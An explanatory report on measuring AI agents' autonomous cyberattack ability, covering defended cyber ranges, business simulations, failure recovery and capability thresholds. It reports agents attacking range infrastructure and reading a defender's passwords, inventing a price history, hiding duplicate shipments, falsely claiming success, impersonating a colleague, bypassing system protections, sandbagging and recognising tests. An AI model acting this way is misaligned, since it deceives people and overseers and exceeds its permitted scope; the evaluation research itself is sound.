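An AI defender can change the network during a run without following a script. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, researchers from Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and the range provider CYBER RANGES had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without a defender. The defender could change passwords, block addresses and isolate machines, among other things. It used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model intended to run on an organization's own computers.

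| Network | Attacker alone | One machine defended | Whole network defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags | 0 flags |
| Large company, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags | 0 flags |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines | not tested | 6 machines (Opus 4.6) or 11 (alias2-mini) |
| Military exercise | 16 machines | not tested | 0 machines (both defenders) |

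The researchers' main result is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent of its unopposed level. The 55 percent comes from the enterprise exercise, where the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 when unopposed. But this range leaves out the weaker defenses. Guarding one machine in the small company left the attacker with two thirds of its flags, and guarding one in the large company left it with 90 percent or more. The alias2-mini defender in the enterprise exercise locked itself out after four hours and didn't reduce the attacker's total.

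Most of the zeros are weak evidence that the attacker couldn't adapt. In the large company, the defenders blocked traffic to every machine before the attacker was established. No attacker could have adapted to that, and the company's own customers couldn't have reached the servers either. A fairer test would include simulated customers and penalize the defender for cutting them off.

The changes also came too early to test adaptation well. In both exercises, the defender had a 30-minute head start. In the two companies, it started alongside the attacker but finished its first round of protection within 15 minutes, while the unopposed attacker took at least 22 minutes to capture a flag. The attacker therefore often faced a better-protected network from the beginning, before it had a working plan for the changes to disrupt.

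The defended and unopposed exercises were also not matched pairs. The unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the military network, whereas the researchers stopped the two defended runs after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes, when the attacker was making no progress. Even without a defender, the attacker took only three machines in its first session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. The result of the shorter defended run is particularly hard to credit to the defender, alias2-mini, because it had put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute that result mainly to protections already in place.

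The best evidence of adaptation comes from the enterprise exercise. The Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords across the network but left a gap in its own monitoring system. The attacker found the gap, obtained a new password and took control of the network's central directory. This took 12 hours 9 minutes, about three times as long as the 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender. The attacker retained all of its success as measured by control of the directory, but only 55 percent as measured by the number of machines it controlled, which fell from 11 to six. One of the two unopposed sessions also ended with only six machines, because several workstations crashed, so the drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

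The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers think this made the defenders look better at detection than they are. Some of its adaptations were also unwanted. When the defender blocked its targets, it began attacking the systems that hosted the range, and in one experiment it read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords, from a computer the two agents shared. The researchers added explicit limits and moved the agents to separate machines. Blocking a route gives an agent a reason to look for another outside the test, so testers should expect more of this behavior in the changed runs than in the unchanged ones.

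### Keeping the test hard as models improve

Static ranges become too easy as models improve. The researchers argue that dynamic ranges avoid this because attackers and defenders benefit from the same progress. This is plausible for some networks, but their results suggest that attack and defense abilities don't have to improve together. For example, alias2-mini captured no flags when it attacked the company networks and similar ones, yet it defended the two companies as well as Opus 4.6 did. Securing a small, well-documented network apparently takes much less ability than breaking into one, so better defenders might stop every attacker from capturing flags, which would make the test as uninformative as one that every attacker passes.

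Even if the two sides kept pace, the score would still be hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time against this year's best defender may be much more dangerous than one that succeeded 40 percent of the time against last year's. Most real networks won't have the newest defender, so their risk could rise while the score stays flat. Results from testers using different defenders would also be hard to compare, since the same attacker took six machines from one defender and 11 from another.

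A tester can recover most of the comparability between results by running each new agent under three conditions: with no defender, against a frozen defender, and against the best defender available. Results against the frozen defender show whether attackers are improving, and results against the best one show whether defenders could keep up. An open-weight model suits the frozen role because the tester can store a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial service. Hack The Box, for example, closed Battlegrounds, a platform for live attack and defense that earlier researchers had used, and nobody can now repeat the benchmarks that relied on it. Money is less of an obstacle, since the defenders in the two companies cost between about $1 and $63 per session.

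Even a frozen AI defender will respond a little differently each time, so a scripted defender that always does the same thing at the same milestone gives a cleaner test of how an agent copes with one particular change.

### An obstacle that never reacts

A test that includes defenses does not necessarily test adaptation. *PACEbench* (2025) includes challenges in which the agent must get past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, to reach a simple, known weakness in a website. Its other challenges cover single weaknesses, weaknesses mixed in with other systems, and chains of weaknesses. None of the seven models tested could get past the defenses, and the researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a general threat of cyberattack. Later results on Zero Energy show that this conclusion is out of date.

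The filter was there from the start and followed the same kind of rules throughout. An agent whose usual method failed had to try another, which takes some flexibility, but its situation had not changed. The failures could simply mean that the models lacked the technical skill to evade a filter. A tester could use the same material to test adaptation by leaving the filter off until the agent had found the weakness, then switching it on in half of the runs.

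### A simulated year in business

Simulated businesses let testers watch agents adapt to change over much longer periods. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a startup for a simulated year, which takes several hundred turns. It manages employees and chooses contracts while its payroll grows and some clients try to exploit it. The agent sees only part of the situation, and the effects of a bad decision may appear much later.

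*YC-Bench* tested 12 models, running each three times. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of 200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.27 million and GLM-5, an open-weight model, averaged 1.21 million. Failure to spot hostile clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies. In the terms of the table above, these agents had information that proved false and noticed too late or not at all.

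Note-taking was the best predictor of success. The scaffold regularly cut off the older part of an agent's history, so the agent could keep that information only in a scratchpad. The models that used the scratchpad most tended to do best, but more notes might not have helped the others, because a model that takes good notes may also plan better. The researchers also found that agents often worked out the right strategy and then failed to follow it, which is a good reason to record both what an agent writes about a change and what it does afterward.

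Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated and real businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at finding low prices, either by bargaining or by changing suppliers. The steady rate shows that they didn't drift, but not that they adapted, since an agent could keep writing at the same rate to a supplier that had closed.

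GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models each ran the business alone six times, then competed in four games with their machines at the same location. The last column is calculated from Andon Labs' figures.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
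| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

Opus 5.5 kept the largest share, but that doesn't show it was the most adaptable. Three machines at one location compete for the same customers, so even a perfect agent would probably earn less there than alone, and an agent that sells less to begin with has less to lose. GPT-6 Sol still made the most money and won three of the four games.

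The agents behaved consistently, but not always honestly. Opus 5.5 considered joining price-fixing schemes about thirty times and refused every time, but it invented a price history to get a better deal from a supplier. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Money gained through such tricks counts as much toward the final balance as money gained through good planning, so a tester has to read the log to find out how an agent coped with a change.

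Agents may also recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper about it. It assumed that a supplier's collapse and customers' complaints were staged as part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th. Its suspicion may have made it order cautiously, though the item doesn't establish that. On another test, recognizing the test could raise an agent's score, because an agent that expects its supplier to fail can line up a second one in advance. Testers should therefore keep the kind and timing of each change secret.

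### From business to hostile settings

Some of the skills these tests measure should also matter in an intrusion, because any agent in a long campaign has to keep a record of what it knows, doubt what others tell it and act on its own conclusions. But a cheating supplier in a simulation follows its designers' instructions and doesn't study the agent. A human defender may watch an intruder for days and set a trap, and the agent may get no clear sign that the situation has changed until it loses all its access.

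The rankings on Vending-Bench 2 and Irregular's attack scenarios agree in part. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GLM-5.2 on the attack scenarios despite similar technical skills, but Andon Labs gives them nearly the same Vending-Bench 2 balance, $8,018 for Opus 4.6 and $8,314 for GLM-5.2. That gap is well within the margins of error. For this pair, similar business results didn't mean similar results in a simulated attack, though two models are far too few to support a general conclusion.

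Success in simulation may not carry over even to real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise companies and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra spent very little, made no sales and came first with an average loss of $89. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would do over a year. But it shows that a score based on losses can favor an agent that does very little, and a campaign test that penalized detection but not inactivity would have the same flaw.

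To find out whether adaptation in particular carries over, a tester could run the same agents in both settings, closing the agent's main supplier on day 100 in half of the vending runs and its main route at a set milestone in half of the cyber runs. The tester could then compare how much success the agents retain in each setting, rather than how much they earn.

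## Testing recovery from the agent's own failures

In the library campaign, the petition form had no space for an address, which made the signatures invalid. Recovery took four stages: noticing that the signatures were invalid, finding out why, printing a new form and going back to everyone who had signed, and returning to the plan in time for the vote. An agent can fail at any of these stages, so a tester who records only whether it recovered won't know which one needs attention.

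### How each stage fails

Agents have the most trouble noticing failures that produce no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multistep tasks and planted a fault in most of the trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. They also did so in 26.8 percent of trials in which the call had worked. If false alarms are equally common when there is a fault, the agents noticed only about 44 percent of the wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference.

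An agent that misses a failure often reports success, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign with credentials that did not work. On one set of personal-app tasks, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of success in 75.8 percent of failures by agents that signal when they have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. The tester should therefore check the state of the network directly. Asking another model to judge the transcript is a poor substitute. On a second set of tasks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, no AI judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

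An agent that knows something failed but not why may repeat the same attempt or try something else at random. Exact repetition was rare in Kraishan's trials. Agents made the same call three or more times in a row after only 0.8 to 1.8 percent of faults, though they used the same tool that many times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2 percent. Models that reason at length before acting changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their ordinary counterparts but noticed faults 9.3 points less often. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often, so a change of approach is not evidence that the agent has found the cause.

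Undoing the damage requires knowing what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that succeed but whose confirmation never arrives. Two small models completed 83.5 percent of normal runs. When they repeated those successful runs with a lost confirmation, they completed 46.7 percent. Under a simple rule that made the agents retry, 53.3 percent of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as charging a customer twice. This figure shows how risky retrying can be, not how often a model would choose to do it.

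The last stage is resuming the plan, when an agent may give up too early. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) placed agents in a test installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Some agents received advice that listed the unfinished steps and instructed them to report the task as incomplete if any step stayed blocked, while others received a neutral reminder. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 points. In 20 cases, the agent succeeded with the reminder and failed with the advice. The obstacle each time was a rate limit of one or five seconds, but the advised agent did not try again. In a separate experiment, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did 7.9 points worse with advice. Giving an agent permission to stop helps with containment but can lower its recovery score.

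### Counting natural failures

Evaluators can measure recovery by reading the transcripts of ordinary runs and marking every failure the agent made, noticed and repaired. The advantage is that these are the agent's own failures, in the proportions that normally occur.

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) classifies about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models. Agents made an average of 2.09 errors in successful runs and recovered from 95.0 percent of them, compared with 2.71 errors and 73.5 percent in failed runs. Successful runs therefore had about 0.1 unrepaired errors each, and failed runs about 0.7. Snorkel AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers, concludes that recovery separates success from failure more than avoiding errors does. This is partly true by definition, because a run with a serious unrepaired error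 usually fails. Recovery also varied by type of error, with agents recovering from 85 percent of errors in typing commands but only 35 percent of network errors, some of which no agent could have fixed.

Evaluators can also use transcripts to find when a failure becomes irreversible. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. By step 7, agents in half of the runs had made the error that eventually caused the failure. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble. The models date from 2025, and a better agent might have recovered later than these did. But the order suggests that an agent that waits for an error message will often respond too late to recover.

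For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also found that no response removed an error, but they examined only failed runs, so this is not evidence that agents never recover.

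Annotators need a fixed set of categories, and researchers have proposed several. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the step that caused a run to fail and assigns it one of nine categories. *AgentAtlas* (2026) uses the same nine, which include misreading a result, working from contaminated memory, and "recovery failure" (a poor response to an earlier mistake). *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes looping, stopping too early and failing to stop. One label per run is too coarse for estimating a repair rate, because if an agent repairs three errors and misses a fourth, the label covers only the fourth. The tester needs a separate record for each failure, showing how many of the four stages the agent completed.

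The main weakness of counting is that the annotator has to find the failures. Any failure that both the agent and the annotator miss is left out, which makes the repair rate look better than it is. Natural failures also become scarce as agents improve. An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right makes about 1.6 failures in a full 32-step run, so collecting 50 failures takes about 31 runs. At 99 percent, it takes about 156 runs.

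### Planting faults and starting from damage

The tester can instead cause a known number of failures at chosen points and compare each faulty run with a clean one. Each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once, and later calls still worked, so recovery was always possible. Kraishan also excluded trials in which the agent never used the affected tool.

Two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values had no clear effect on the final state, but losing a tool lowered agreement to 39.9 percent. The clean runs were essential because a tester who assumed that undisturbed runs always end in the same state would have concluded that all four faults did harm.

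The scoring rule also needs care, because the state an agent leaves behind matters more for judging danger than the format of its report. Gupta found that 318 of 1,879 runs with known outcomes left the correct files and issues behind but failed the full requirements, in every case partly because the final report was not in the required format.

Planted tool faults are an imperfect substitute for an agent's own mistakes. When a tool times out, the agent's action fails even though the agent did nothing wrong, and an agent may doubt a tool more readily than its own conclusions. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer by corrupting the model's own output. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 percent of runs with a malformed tool call. The test ended any run in which the output contained no valid action, so agents never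 recovered from that fault.

Testers can also start the agent in the middle of a failure. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which a weak model first fails at command-line tasks and other models then take over. The models that took over averaged 11.2 percent, compared with 26.3 percent on the original tasks. Part of the drop probably arises because the tasks the weak model failed are likely to be harder than average. A fairer comparison is between agents given different information about the same failed attempt. They did best when they saw only the damaged environment, worse with a summary of the attempt, and worst with the full history.

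These were 2025 models recovering from a different model's mistakes. To test an agent on its own mistakes, the tester can restart it from saved copies of its failed runs, and should also let some copies continue without a recovery attempt. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) makes this comparison because trying to recover can ruin a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Planting faults works better than reading transcripts for measuring how well an agent recovers from a given kind of fault, but transcripts are better for finding out which kinds occur. A tester who can do both should use the transcripts to decide how much weight to give each kind of planted fault.

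### Estimating the repair rate

Suppose a tester plants 50 faults, of which 30 produce an error message and 20 don't. The results are invented:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Noticed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error message | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Without an error message | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| All | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The agent notices 80 percent of the faults and repairs 75 percent of those it notices, so its repair rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If it also gets 95 percent of steps right the first time, the chance that a step ends well is

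0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98

and by the chain formula it completes 0.98^32, or about 52 percent, of 32-step campaigns, up from 19 percent without repairs.

The estimate is imprecise even if the step rate is exactly right. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 30 repairs out of 50 is 46 to 72 percent, which puts campaign success between 42 and 64 percent.

The mix of faults matters as much. This agent repairs 83 percent of faults that produce an error message and 25 percent of those that don't. If four fifths of the natural failures in its transcripts produce no message, its repair rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.37, and it completes 36 percent of campaigns. A tester who planted only timeouts, which produce error messages, would predict 76 percent.

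### When errors lead to more errors

The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the researchers name a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All except the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

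To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then checked whether it added correctly at turn 100, starting from whatever total it had. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. With an entirely correct history, the largest models stayed nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation alone did not explain their errors. Seeing their own earlier mistakes had made them more likely to make new ones.

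Models trained to think before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the other models, removing old answers from the history reduced it. Leading agents now think before acting, so the effect may be small for them, though Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic tasks. The experiment measures how errors spread rather than how agents repair them, because the model was never told that a total was wrong. A tester can check for the effect by comparing an agent's success on the steps just after a planted fault with its success on the same steps in clean runs. If the agent does worse after the fault, the chain formula overestimates its chances.

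### The half-life model

Several researchers have tried to infer recovery from how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. The success rate at length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The model fit METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts that the 80 percent time horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

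A constant failure rate is compatible with any fixed repair rate, though Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The invented agent above has a half-life of about 34 steps, because 0.98^34 is about one half. An agent that repaired nothing but got 98 percent of steps right the first time would have the same half-life.

Later analysis went against the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

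S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

in which λ sets the time scale and k shows how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, which could mean that humans correct their errors better. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and gave up the constant rate.

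That may have been premature, because averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest (invented figures). It succeeds on 73 percent of 15-minute tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 73 percent success at 15 minutes would give 8 percent at two hours. The agent therefore seems to fail less as it goes on, even though its failure rate is constant within each task, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures.

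In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't separate these explanations, but that repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of the same task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In the invented mixture, two runs of a 15-minute task both succeed 58 percent of the time, and one run of a 30-minute task also succeeds 58 percent of the time. If the failure rate fell during a task, two runs would both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks more than twice as long.

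When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main estimates showed a declining rate with 95 percent confidence. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. Results from the newer release depended on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes, among other things, that runs are independent and that long tasks aren't harder per minute than short ones. A constant rate therefore doesn't describe the average over all tasks, but it could still hold within each task. These curves don't show individual repairs, so a tester can't calculate a repair rate from them. Zhao suggests running progressively longer versions of the same task and planting errors in them.

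### What persistence means

An agent that keeps trying after a failure may be recovering, repeating itself blindly or trying to get around the task's limits. All three can produce the same number of attempts. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones, so repetition alone is not a sign of failure.

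Wang and colleagues describe a run that went wrong in two of these ways. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some software was located. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", which was outside the task. It also sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting uselessly for a reply. In the AISI incident, agents persisted beyond the test and came into contact with real people.

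A successful repair can override a limit. Snorkel AI, for example, counts it as a recovery when an agent uses an installation option that bypasses the system's protection against changes to the system's own software. This is probably harmless inside a disposable test machine, but an agent with the same habit could treat an access restriction as an error to fix.

The tester can classify a retry by what happened between attempts. If the agent changed something in response to the last result, or had reason to expect the obstacle to pass, it was trying to recover. Otherwise, it was repeating itself. The tester should leave repairs that break the task's limits out of the repair rate but still report them, because a real attacker might welcome them. It also helps to include faults that persistence can't solve. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a benchmark, Bench2Robust, in which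 the right response may be to retry, switch to an equivalent tool or recognize that no path remains. An agent that always retries would do well only on the faults where retrying is the right response.

### Recovery when someone is watching

In most of these experiments, the only downside of a retry is the time it takes. In a defended network, each attempt may also alert the defenders. Similarly, if the residents go back to every house with a corrected petition, the developer may hear about it and ask the council to vote early. Irregular includes monitoring tools in CyScenarioBench that respond to what the agent does, but it has not published repair rates.

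Noise during repairs can greatly reduce campaign success. As an invented example, suppose the agent with a repair rate of 0.60 needs five visible actions for each repair, and each action has a 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm that ends the campaign. The agent completes a repair undetected 77 percent of the time, which lowers its effective repair rate to 0.46 and its campaign success from 52 to 42 percent. If each repair takes 20 visible actions, the effective rate is 0.22 and campaign success is 28 percent. Two agents with the same repair rate on an undefended range could therefore differ considerably in campaign success on a defended one.

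Repairing is better than not repairing in this example, because an unrepaired failure ends the campaign. But when the agent has another route, it might do better to abandon a machine than to spend 20 actions restoring its access. A false alarm is worse still, since the agent takes the risk of a repair when nothing was broken. An agent that checks and retries everything could score very well on an undefended range but be caught early on a defended one.

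The tester can measure this effect by planting the same faults on two copies of the range, one that only logs alarms and one where an alarm ends the run. The tester then compares the difference in completions between the two copies with the difference when no faults are planted. The change in that difference shows how much of the agent's recovery depends on nobody responding to alarms.

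## Judging what a score says about danger

After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access (quoted in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*). The conclusion specifies the kind of target and the access assumed, and "at least" allows for abilities the range didn't test. Someone deciding whether to release a model or strengthen a network needs a statement like this rather than a completion rate alone.

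### From the range to a real attack

Most ranges differ from real targets in several ways, and the differences don't all push the score in the same direction.

| Difference | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No active defenders | Too high for a network that someone is watching |
| No penalty for being noticed | Too high, unless the victim would not respond anyway |
| Starting access given | Too high, unless the attacker already has a way in |
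| One known objective | Too high for an agent that must choose its own target, too low for an attacker who would accept several outcomes |
| Safeguards disabled | Too high for users of the public version, about right for a stolen or open-weight model |
| Agent suspects a test | Could be either |

Defenders and penalties should be considered together, since an alarm matters only if someone responds to it. A tester can't correct for their absence by counting the alarms on an undefended range and assuming that each would have ended the run, because an agent with no reason to stay hidden may set off alarms it could have avoided. It is better to run the test again with instructions to stay hidden and alarms that have consequences.

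When test runs start inside a company's network, multiplying the agent's success rate by the share of companies it could enter can understate its overall success rate, because companies that are easy to enter probably have weaker networks inside too. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of these runs and could get into 20 percent of companies (invented figures). Multiplying gives 12 percent. But if the agent would complete 90 percent of campaigns in the companies it can enter, the true figure is 18 percent.

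A known objective helps the agent because it doesn't have to decide what is worth taking. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people made that decision. But a range gives credit only for reaching its own objective, while a thief who fails to reach the customer database may settle for the payroll data. An agent with a 30 percent chance of reaching each of three such targets would have about a 66 percent chance of reaching at least one if the chances were independent, and closer to 30 percent if the same obstacle protected all three.

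Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the Zero Energy result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could get into a real company, because AISI disabled the safeguards. A refusal rate isn't enough to adjust the score for this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A campaign that needed ten forbidden requests would almost never succeed if each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through. But the chances aren't independent, because a trick that works once will often work again, and a user can also split or reword a request. Only a run with the safeguards on, directed by someone trying to get around them, gives a usable number.

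An agent that suspects it is being tested may deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without detection when instructed to, which doesn't show that it tends to do so on its own. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a transcript with no sign of suspicion is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Suspicion can also raise a score. An agent may take risks because it thinks the people it meets are simulated, as Mythos 5 did, or keep searching because it assumes that a test must have a solution.

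Once the tester has ruled out cheating and outside help, a high score is better evidence of ability than a low one. An agent can underperform on purpose, which would make a low score meaningless, but it can't complete a range by pretending to be more capable than it is.

Whether a score is a lower bound depends on what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better scaffolds and methods may bring out more. That is sensible for what the model can do under the test's conditions. But a 60 percent completion rate on an undefended range is not a lower bound on success against defended companies, because the true rate there could be much lower.

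### Thresholds for dangerous capability

Developers' policies connect test results to decisions through thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, a model can reach either level by finding and exploiting flaws or by carrying out whole attacks:

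| Level | Exploit clause | Campaign clause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Automates end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develops working exploits, without human intervention | Devises and executes novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

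The Critical campaign clause describes roughly what a campaign test measures, with the goal as the mission order. But the clause specifies no success rate, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty can "devise and execute" such attacks. It also doesn't define "hardened" or "novel". And a model can be rated Critical by meeting only the other clause, so the rating doesn't show that it can coordinate a campaign.

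GPT-6 Astra is the first model to receive that rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is almost entirely about exploits. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a browser component. The model scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During this test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

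These findings are serious, but they don't fully match the wording of the exploit clause. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The clause also rules out human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI describes the rating as a conclusion from the whole investigation. A cautious developer has good reason to decide this way, since waiting for proof on every system would take too long.

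The best public evidence for the campaign clause came three months later, from Zero Energy. The agents received only an objective, and AISI reports that they found attack paths that Zero Energy's designers had not put there. In AISI's view, the result supports the Critical rating of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing matters to anyone using the rating as evidence, because in September the rating mainly reflected technical skill.

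The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then released the model on 3 September, so the rating affected the conditions of release more than the decision to release. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It also applied safeguards to its internal use, because a misaligned model could cause harm without a malicious user.

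### Autonomy in company policy and law

OpenAI has a separate category, long-range autonomy, that is close to the capacity to coordinate a campaign. It defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes deceiving people when the attack requires it, so a cyber range with no simulated staff tests only part of this ability.

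The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework treats long-range autonomy as a research category, which means that OpenAI studies it but has set no High or Critical threshold for it. It matters in combination with other capabilities. If a model is High or Critical in cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also warns that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might get past the isolation and monitoring it relies on to track every other risk.

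This arrangement makes sense if planning does harm mainly through other skills. A model that can plan for months but can't break into anything needs different safeguards from one that can do both. But without a threshold for coordination, improvements in it don't trigger a decision by themselves. A model could go from losing track of a campaign after an hour to running one for a week while its exploit scores stayed the same. The High and Critical campaign clauses might apply, but only if OpenAI's tests run long enough to show the change.

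Legal duties now overlap with these voluntary policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework OpenAI must have under California's frontier AI law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller disasters than the company's voluntary framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It divides cyber risk into three tiers, and the highest repeats the wording of the Critical threshold. Its examples for that tier include "self-directed campaign orchestration", adaptation to hardened defenses, and sustained operations without human intervention.

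Campaigns appear in the examples for all three tiers, however. Tier 1 includes help with coordinated campaigns against several organizations, and Tier 2 includes long, stealthy campaigns as well as short, aggressive ones. The tiers differ mostly in how well protected the targets are and how much the model does without people, so a test result is useful under this scheme only if the tester reports both. OpenAI adds that its routine tests can help rule out a new tier, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it. To decide that, OpenAI also looks at expert testing and other evidence.

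### Two meanings of "hardened"

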